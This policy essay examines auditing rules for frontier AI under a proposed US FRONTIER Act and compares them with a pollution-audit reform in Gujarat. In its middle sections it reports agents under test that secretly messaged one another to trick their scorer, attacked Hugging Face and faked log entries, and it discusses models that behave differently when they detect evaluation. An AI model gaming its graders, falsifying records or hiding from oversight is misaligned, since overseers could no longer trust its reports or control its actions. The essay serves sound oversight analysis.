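The bill also doesn't specify what to compare the model with. Suppose customers already have an older model that provides $18 billion of the $20 billion in benefits. The new model adds only $2 billion, so it would fail if most of the $10.1 billion in expected harm was also new. The new model would pass if the assessor instead compared it with having no model at all. Internal use is even harder to assess, because the main benefit of a model used only inside the company may be that it helps build later models. An assessor would have to decide whether to count the later models' benefits, and presumably their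 risks too.

Very unlikely disasters could dominate the calculation. A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion at the value used above, which is enough on its own to make the example model fail. An assessor could exclude this risk because the Act covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, but people in the industry disagree about whether the risk of extinction is remote. Reuters reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic partly because, he said, people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Under the same law, an assessor might fail every leading model or pass them all, depending on how seriously they took that belief.

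The difficulty of estimating probabilities is not a good reason to prefer the Act's test to an absolute limit, because an assessor applying that test would need much the same estimates of risk and would also have to forecast the benefits. Most of the information about the benefits would come from the developer, which would have an incentive to be optimistic.

GPT-6.1 Astra might well have met this standard. A model's deception and its disregard for instructions would count against it only to the extent that they contributed to a catastrophic risk, and the expected benefits of a more capable ChatGPT could be very large. An IVO could have approved the safeguards on a model that OpenAI itself thought unfit to release. The compliance audit would help only if OpenAI had written its stricter standard into its framework.

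Congress could keep the comparison of benefits and risks and also require developers to adopt any safeguard whose cost is small compared with the harm it would prevent. US radiation rules have a similar structure. They limit the doses that workers and the public may receive, and also require operators to keep doses as far below those limits as they reasonably can. Under the second requirement, the developer in the example would have to use the filter. A very large benefit could still justify a very large risk unless Congress also set an absolute limit on risk.

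### Who should write the standard

Democrats and Republicans both support bills that would make frontier developers adopt a risk-based framework, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a review the law firm Crowell & Moring published after the midterms. The two parties have not settled who should decide what counts as safe enough.

The Foundation for American Innovation, where King works, and Fathom both support the FRONTIER Act's approach of setting one broad standard in law and letting private verifiers compete on methods. King argues that technical criteria written into a statute today would soon be wrong. He thinks even the model might stop being the right thing to regulate, because controls on a model can miss what customers later do with it. He traces the Act's approach to an April 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield,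 a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They proposed that the government set objectives and licensed private regulators compete to find the best ways to meet them. Fathom praises the bill for setting "one public standard", the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, without fixing a testing method in statute.

The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September asked for binding standards set by the government. Such standards would apply equally to every developer, and the officials who wrote them would have to defend them in public.

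King and Fathom have a strong argument against putting technical details in a statute, which Congress may not amend for decades. The argument is much weaker against regulations, because an agency can revise them when the science changes, and the bill requires the Under Secretary to review the framework requirements at least once a year. The coalition could therefore have its binding standards without fixing today's tests in statute.

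A single broad standard also leaves value judgments to the verifiers, not just methods. In the example above, the assessor valued each life at $10 million and the model passed. Another assessor who accepted every probability but valued each life at $25 million would put the expected harm from the pathogen at $25 billion, and the model would fail. Better testing would not settle that disagreement, because it is about how much risk the public should bear in return for the benefits. The developer would also choose which of the two assessors to hire. An IVO can lose its licence for poor work, but if the Under Secretary had approved both methods, it would be hard to call either one poor.

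The government should therefore decide the value questions: how to weigh deaths against economic gains, which remote risks to include, what to compare a model with, and whether any risk is too high to accept. Verifiers could then compete at finding dangers and estimating their probability, tasks where competition is more likely to help. This would keep most of what King wants. He already proposes that Congress pay for CAISI to develop shared methods while other officials handle licensing and enforcement.

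The Under Secretary might be able to do much of this under the existing text, because the bill calls for regulations within 180 days that include minimum requirements for the IVOs' assessments. The regulations could require every IVO to use the same value for a life and the same baseline. An absolute limit would be harder to defend legally, because it could conflict with the Act's definition by ruling out a model whose benefits outweighed its risks.

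### What the framework rules would add

Separate regulations, also due within 180 days of enactment, would set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks. The U.S. House text already lists what a framework must cover, including the developer's risk thresholds, how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights from theft, how it responds to safety incidents, and how it incorporates widely accepted practices for reducing risk.

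For each topic, though, the bill requires only information about how the developer handles it. A company could describe a very high threshold or a weak defence against theft and still cover the topic, so a real minimum would have to come mainly from the regulations. The Under Secretary must address every topic but could do so in very different ways. On the theft of weights, for example, one rule might require developers only to describe their security measures, which a company could do without improving them. Another might require measures that could withstand a well-funded criminal group.

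The regulations could also require every framework to include a procedure for finding further ways to reduce risk and adopting those that cost little. The compliance auditor would then check whether the developer had followed the procedure, even if its models already passed the benefit test. This requirement would matter most for large developers below the top tier, which have no IVO.

The Under Secretary would have only about six months to publish a proposal, take comments and issue final rules, while also setting up a new office and writing the licensing rules for IVOs. The bill would require large developers to publish their frameworks one year after enactment even if the regulations are late, so the first frameworks might contain whatever standards the companies had chosen.

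It is also unclear who would check the frameworks against the regulations. The compliance auditor checks whether a company follows its framework, but has no express duty to check whether the framework meets the government's requirements. For developers without an IVO, the Under Secretary's staff would probably have to do this.

If an auditor found that a company's framework didn't meet the minimum requirements issued under section 3, the company might dispute the fine. The bill's fines for framework violations apply to breaches of section 4, which requires a framework to cover the listed topics but doesn't mention those minimum requirements. A court might read the two sections together, since the requirements would otherwise have little effect. Congress could remove the doubt by adding to section 4 that every framework must also satisfy the Under Secretary's regulations.

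## What auditors must see, and what their tests can show

An assessor who must estimate the chance of a catastrophe needs information that only the developer has, and much of it is about the company more than the model.

### The evidence an audit needs

| Evidence | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The model as customers get it | Can a user get past the safeguards? |
| The model with its safeguards off | What could it do if the safeguards failed or someone stole it? |
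| Training records, including copies of the model saved along the way | Did training reward cheating or deception? |
| The company's own test records, including abandoned tests | Did the company look hard enough, and did it report what it found? |
| Logs of internal use | What has the model done during real work? |
| Security controls | Who could copy or alter the weights? |
| Minutes, messages and sign-offs | Who decided to go ahead, and what did they know? |
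| Staff interviews | What is missing from the records? |

A model's safeguards include separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests, and training that teaches the model to refuse them. If an auditor tests only the protected model and it refuses to help with a cyberattack, the auditor doesn't learn whether it could have helped. A thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards. OpenAI (2026) said in August that some outside cyber tests lower the safeguards to measure the model's underlying ability. It also disclosed that two of its testing partners had reported incidents in which models went beyond a test's intended boundaries. An auditor who asks for an unprotected model therefore needs a secure place to run it.

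Interviews with employees matter because auditors can't request records they don't know exist. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

### What the FRONTIER Act would open

The U.S. House text gives both the compliance auditor and the IVO a right to timely access to materials, records, personnel, systems and any other information "reasonably necessary" for their work. That is broad enough to cover every row of the table, but the bill doesn't mention unprotected models, training records or internal messages by name. A company could argue, often correctly, that a compliance auditor doesn't need a model with its safeguards off. That argument would be harder to make to an IVO, which has to judge whether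 the safeguards are adequate.

The two access clauses let a developer restrict a compliance auditor more than an IVO. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and can limit note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. The clause lists the interests these restrictions may protect, including trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, but doesn't require the restrictions to be reasonable. Restrictions on an IVO must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

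There is a good case for on-site review, because a log of a successful hack is partly a set of instructions and auditors should not take model weights off-site. A ban on notes is much harder to justify. Suppose an auditor reads 400 test records and finds that 30 are missing a required signature. If the company disputes the finding six weeks later, an auditor without notes can't show which 30. Congress could apply the "narrowly tailored" rule to both kinds of audit and let auditors keep their working papers in a locked room at the company. The bill already requires the developer and the IVO to keep the materials supporting each adequacy report for at least five years, but it has no such rule for a compliance auditor's materials.

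An IVO must also report any material limitation on its scope, access or information. A compliance auditor has to describe only the methods it used and the kind of information it reviewed, so it could report interviewing 12 employees without disclosing that it had asked to interview 30. Extending the IVO's duty to compliance auditors would add almost no work and would make it more embarrassing for a company to refuse an auditor's request.

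Developers and auditors will disagree about what access is reasonably necessary. The bill has a 30-day procedure for disputes over redactions in an IVO's report, but its access clauses contain no procedure for disputes over access. The Attorney General could sue for a penalty and an injunction, but a lawsuit could easily outlast the six months between reports. The Under Secretary could prevent many of these disputes by listing, in the minimum requirements for assessments, the evidence that an IVO must see.

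### How sure an auditor can be

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion on very different grounds, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show the difference. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The auditor takes less on trust at the higher levels and examines the whole organisation.

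Level 1 is the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. Level 2 is its near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company more fully. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any material deception by the company. According to the paper, levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, and companies and governments should fund research and pilots.

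For example, if a developer claims to have run 500 tests of whether its model would help someone make biological weapons, an auditor at a low level might read the company's summary and repeat a few of the tests. An auditor at a higher level would get the raw records of all 500 and check a random sample. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to establish that the company hadn't run another 500 tests with worse results and hidden them. That would require a trustworthy account of what the company's computers had been doing, which is one reason the highest level is so hard to reach.

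An IVO with the access the Act provides could probably work at level 2. But the official who signs its report must certify that it "is accurate and does not omit any material information". An auditor who can't rule out deception can't honestly certify that, only that a proper search found nothing wrong. The Under Secretary's regulations could require each report to state its level of assurance, so that readers don't overestimate what the signature guarantees.

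Brundage and colleagues have a professional interest in more auditing, since several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies. Their scale is still useful to people who want less auditing, because they can use it to describe how little an existing review has established.

The European Union emphasizes model testing more than the FRONTIER Act does. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to test each model themselves and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe. They can also proceed without it if they search early and find no qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting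 20 working days, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code is also more specific than the Act about access to the model. Depending on the test, evaluators should get the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The company must also give them enough time, and the Code gives 20 working days as an example of an adequate period for most evaluations. The Act gives auditors a wider right to see records and staff. Its regulations could borrow the Code's list, which would settle in advance whether auditors can test the version with the fewest safeguards.

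### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 led to the most detailed outside examination of an AI accident so far. OpenAI was testing *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data, as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible.

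OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and much of this traffic concerned ways to trick the program that scored the tests. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The agents wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had got the flag in the intended way, so many also looked for ways to falsify those transcripts.

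Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another nonprofit. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site. The three spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought.

For the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. To test how complete this collection was, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Checking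 one record against another is a standard auditing technique, but it works only if the auditor can get both.

The investigation was limited to seven questions agreed between OpenAI and the investigators. These didn't include how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its planned fixes were adequate, or how the agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers, and they had to request data rather than retrieve it themselves.

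The investigators had little time for the amount of material, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so they had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents made errors that the humans missed for some time, and one invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that their assistants had lied to them but couldn't rule it out. The investigators used roughly $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. An auditor under the Act would also need computing on this scale, and the bill doesn't specify who would pay for it.

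OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. They say OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also admit they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting. A legal right of access would weaken that pressure, because a company couldn't respond to an unwelcome report by refusing access next time.

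According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation, which could take weeks or months, would trace the misbehaviour to its origins in training and judge whether the developer's fixes dealt with the cause. An Under Secretary who orders an extra assessment after such an incident should also set its questions, so that the company can't narrow them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

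On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this with "employee-like access". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk directly to staff. It also acknowledges that no standards exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

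The companies and the evaluators were soon negotiating over who would control publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but didn't seek approval over the full text.

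Of the two, Anthropic has gone further. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

OpenAI took another month. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, names four assessors:

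- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, to examine whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

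ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. But they have less contact with staff than an employee would. Von Arx pointed out that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak with, and can withhold information to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

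The restriction on using what employees say may matter more. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team skipped a test to meet a deadline. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find a record of it, readers will learn only that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The rule has some justification, since employees can be mistaken and publishing a rumour would be unfair. But the company shouldn't decide whether the engineer's account can be published. An auditor could weigh the account against other evidence and give the company a chance to reply.

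Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses one term in Apollo's favour, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This right resembles the IVO's duty to report restrictions, though Apollo can choose whether to exercise it. An IVO could also ask to interview anyone whose account was reasonably necessary, so OpenAI would find it hard to defend a list of approved employees as "narrowly tailored".

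thezvi makes a more basic criticism: none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That is the job of a compliance audit. The pilots may teach outsiders a lot about OpenAI's models and still leave that question open.

A separate METR study of Anthropic shows what longer access can reveal. Over about 11 weeks, METR analysed internal data and interviewed employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Outsiders couldn't have learned this from released products, because the data included scores for unreleased models. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026),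 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details could help other developers speed up too.

McCandlish's argument reasonably supports keeping details from the public, but it doesn't apply to the government. Under the Act, the Under Secretary and the Attorney General could read an IVO's unredacted report and its supporting materials on request, so someone outside the company could check whether a deleted passage described how to speed up development or just contained bad news.

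### Why a clean test result is weak evidence

When a model fails a safety test, the auditor has found a definite problem. A pass is much harder to interpret.

In November 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, and its US counterpart published their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The British testers set the model hacking challenges at several levels of difficulty. It solved 90% of those at the level of a technically minded non-expert and 36% of those at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, against 29% at the apprentice level for the best earlier model tested. The institutes noted that they had limited time and resources. Their figures are a fair measure of how the model did on those challenges with the tools they gave it, but a determined attacker might get more out of it with better tools and several months to work.

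Newer models have made the problem worse, because they can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation and oversight. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would deceive its developer. The auditor's test catches 80% of deceptive models and never accuses an honest one, so a clean result lowers the chance of deception to about 5%. If deceptive models often recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 20% of them, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 17%, and the auditor may not know how little they have learned.

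Rare failures are hard to catch even when a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, an auditor who runs 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. A company that runs a million tasks a day would have about 100 such failures a day. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the auditor would need about 30,000 tests, each of which might take an agent hours.

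Some tests are also too easy for the models they are meant to measure. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model from early 2026, got near-perfect scores on tasks that measure the ability to sabotage AI research, and did better than the humans Apollo compared it with. Once a model gets nearly everything right, the test can't show how much more it could do, and a far more capable model could get the same score.

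A model's cheating can also make its scores harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the finished model, a version without guardrails, and the raw chain of thought. METR tried to measure the length of the software tasks the model could complete, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's account before publication.

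In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is "very difficult" to generalize test results much beyond the specific settings in which researchers ran the tests. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in the same article that uncertainty grows as testers move from a single model to a product built on it, and then to groups of agents working together. The Hugging Face attack involved such a group, and testing one agent at a time would have missed the message board.

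An auditor will sometimes have to conclude that the evidence doesn't support an opinion. In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Financial auditors in this position issue a disclaimer of opinion. The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to assess the developer's safeguards in detail and describe the limits on its assessment, but doesn't specify what follows if the IVO can't tell whether the safeguards are adequate. The regulations should make clear that this outcome doesn't count as a favourable finding, because otherwise a developer could benefit from having systems that are hard to test.

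### Evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour

An auditor can check a great deal without testing a model, and the model can't improve the results of these checks by recognising a test. The auditor can find out how many people are able to copy the weights, and can hire specialists to try to steal them. The auditor can also read the company's records to see whether it ran the tests it promised, and whether the person responsible for safety agreed to the release or was overruled. This is the reply to sceptics who might use the weaknesses of testing to argue that Congress shouldn't require audits until the science improves.

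METR has already examined companies in this broader way for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies rather than individual models, and planned to repeat the exercise periodically rather than wait for a model release. The companies decided what non-public information METR could disclose, as voluntary participants usually do.

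This reply is convincing for compliance audits, which depend mostly on what people at the company did. It is less complete for adequacy assessments, because a well-run company with excellent records can still build a model that is more dangerous than anyone there realises. If tests leave it unclear whether a model can do something dangerous, the IVO could assume that it can and assess whether the security and monitoring would still be adequate. This standard is demanding, but an assessor can apply it with the evidence available now.

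Some records also depend on the model more than they appear to. In the Hugging Face incident, about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed contained entries faked by the agents, which showed an agent running one command while it actually ran another. The fakes they found were small, obvious trials, but they couldn't rule out better ones. An auditor who relies on logs of internal use should therefore first check whether the model could have altered them. This is an ordinary computer security question, which the auditor can answer by examining permissions and keeping a second copy of the logs where no agent can reach it.

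## Who the auditors are, who pays them and who checks them

An auditor with full access to a company can still write a lenient report, and a company that chooses its own auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this mainly by licensing the verifiers.

### Getting a licence

Under the U.S. House text, an organisation that wants to become an IVO must submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan must set out the tests and methods the organisation would use, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would prescribe corrective actions and check that a developer had taken them. It must also name any subcontractors and describe the technical qualifications of the people who would do the work.

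Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has shown its independence "from the artificial intelligence industry" and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. Taken literally, both findings would be hard to make. An IVO can only recommend improvements, so its plan cannot ensure that a developer's models are safe. And an IVO that depended on fees from AI developers would hardly be independent of the industry. King describes the independence requirement as independence from the client being assessed, which is more practical but narrower than the bill's wording.

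The licensing regulations would have to define independence. They must require IVOs to report their funding sources and audit their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry.

King hopes the new market will attract former engineers from the major AI companies. They would know where to look for problems, but many probably own shares in their old employer, and a damning report could cost them a lot of money. The regulations could require them to sell the shares or bar them from assessing that company. Firms can have conflicts of interest too. Accenture, which is working with Anthropic on embedded evaluation, also sells services built on Anthropic's models.

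The Under Secretary must also create procedures for forming expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons. The panels would advise on who should get or lose a licence, which would help because a new office is unlikely to have its own experts in virology, hacking and machine learning. The Under Secretary could ignore the panels' advice. The bill sets no conflict-of-interest rules for panellists, though general federal ethics rules might cover them.

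An IVO may subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists. For example, an accounting firm could review a developer's governance and hire a small laboratory to test whether the model helps with biological weapons. The laboratory would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality, and the accounting firm would remain responsible for the whole report. This would let small research groups contribute without building a full audit business. But if three IVOs hired the same laboratory, the number of licensed IVOs would overstate the number of independent opinions.

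### Losing it

The bill lists six findings that require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO has departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change has compromised its independence from the industry.
- Models it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation. The IVO keeps its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer's failure to make that fix was the cause.
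- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has broken its other duties under the Act's section on verification.

Fathom emphasises that the government could revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". The threat of revocation would give an IVO a strong reason to put its doubts in writing, but it would deter leniency less, because catastrophes are rare. If a lenient IVO has one client, whose models have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it has about a 95% chance of getting through ten years without one. The Under Secretary could revoke the licence before any harm occurred, since the ground for revocation is inadequate mitigation, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

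Revocation is also drastic. If only three IVOs were operating, removing one could leave several of the largest developers without a verifier. Accounting regulators face a similar problem. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002, after the Enron scandal, left four large firms to audit most big American companies, and losing another would be very disruptive. The Under Secretary's regulations can require an IVO to take corrective action for lesser failings, but the bill provides no power to fine IVOs.

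### The client chooses

A very large developer must retain "a licensed IVO of its choice", as King puts it. The bill has no clause on who pays the IVO, but presumably the developer would, since it hires the IVO. Under the bill's stricter rules for the simpler compliance audit, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The regulations would have to add similar rules for IVOs.

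An auditor paid a fixed fee still wants to be rehired. Suppose an IVO earns $20 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If it thinks an unfavourable report would lose it the contract, it expects that report to cost it $100 million in revenue. This could affect its judgment in a close case even if nobody offers a bribe.

King expects reputation to keep verifiers honest. He argues that no developer would want an IVO that was known for being slow or incompetent, or that charged more than its competitors. That is a good reason to expect verifiers to be quick, competent and cheap, but not to expect them to be strict, because a strict verifier would embarrass the company paying it. Some developers might want a demanding verifier to impress their own customers or insurers, but many customers would probably only ask whether the verifier had a licence.

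The bill doesn't limit how long an IVO can work for one developer or expressly bar it from selling that developer other services. It also doesn't require a developer to explain why it replaced an IVO. US public companies must disclose a change of auditor within four business days and report recent disagreements with the former auditor. A similar rule would cost AI developers almost nothing and make it harder for them to quietly switch IVOs to get a more favorable opinion.

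### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and report it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, limited each audit firm to three consecutive years at one plant, and could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But auditors and plants both told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors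 were evidently making up their readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. The researchers randomly put 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900. This was enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
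- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits *backchecks*.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the backchecks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system. The auditors there had reported only 7% of plants above the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, compared with 59% in the repeat readings. They had also reported suspiciously many plants just below the limit, placing 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within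 the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to file a false reading of this kind. The improvement didn't come only from more honest firms signing up, because some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new rules. Some false reporting continued, since too many of the particle readings still fell just below the limit.

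About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of it was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had less to fear from an honest report.

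Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they couldn't measure how much each one contributed. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, because reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped when the bonus began. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits.

Gujarat's regulator approved fixed fees, rechecks and random assignment of auditors in 2012 and implemented them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a nonprofit that supported the study. J-PAL says software now assigns the auditors automatically, so neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits which plant.

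### How much of this applies to AI

The FRONTIER Act resembles the system that failed in Gujarat more than the one that replaced it.

| Gujarat reform | Compliance audit under the Act | IVO assessment under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | No: the developer chooses | No: the developer chooses |
| Central payment of a fixed fee | No, but pay can't depend on the result | No payment rule in the bill |
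| Random backchecks | No | The Under Secretary may order a repeat assessment, but need not |
| Bonus for accuracy | No | No |

Auditors in Gujarat's old system could also lose their certificates, but they still filed false reports. This is the most worrying parallel, because the Act controls IVOs mainly by threatening to revoke their licences.

An IVO's assessment is harder to check than a pollution reading from a chimney, which an engineer can repeat with the same kind of equipment. Two honest IVOs could disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and the government can't pay a bonus for accuracy if it doesn't know the right answer. It could still have someone recheck the factual parts of an assessment, such as whether the developer ran a test, what the model scored and how many people could copy the weights.

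Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. The Act's top tier might contain fewer than ten developers, with only a few IVOs to serve them, so a random draw could easily produce a bad match. An IVO would need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better where auditors must invest in getting to know a client.

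Reputation may also matter more in AI. Duflo and colleagues think a concentrated market gives auditors better incentives, although they add that even very concentrated American markets haven't kept reporting reliable without oversight. Existing AI evaluators such as METR also differ greatly from an auditor who sells a report without taking a sample. They exist to find dangerous behaviour, and their staff could probably earn more at the companies they examine. But once the law requires the richest developers to buy assessments, firms more interested in profit will enter the market and may win clients by being easier to work with.

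The experiment is therefore strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can corrupt the results, but weaker evidence of how much another system would improve AI audits. Congress could adapt the reform by having the Under Secretary assign each very large developer a suitable IVO for three years and pay the IVO from a levy on those developers. A developer could object if it documented a conflict of interest or a security problem. Congress would probably need to change the bill, which requires developers to retain an IVO themselves. The bill charges large developers a registration fee, but only to cover the cost of registration.

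Backchecks would be easier to add. The Under Secretary can already require an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, and can order "a licensed IVO" to prepare it, which seems to allow a different IVO to do it. The regulations could commit the office to rechecking a random share of factual findings every year. Random selection matters because an IVO that knew which findings would be rechecked could be careful with only those.

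### Inspecting the auditors

US financial auditing is a less radical model. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after Enron and other scandals. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the board registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. It annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies and inspects the others once every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*.

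The board's inspectors select some of a firm's audits and read the files. They put the most serious failures in Part I.A of the inspection report, which covers audits where the firm didn't have enough evidence for its opinion. Such a failure doesn't mean the client's accounts were wrong. Inspectors tend to pick riskier audits, so the failure rates in these reports don't represent all of a firm's work.

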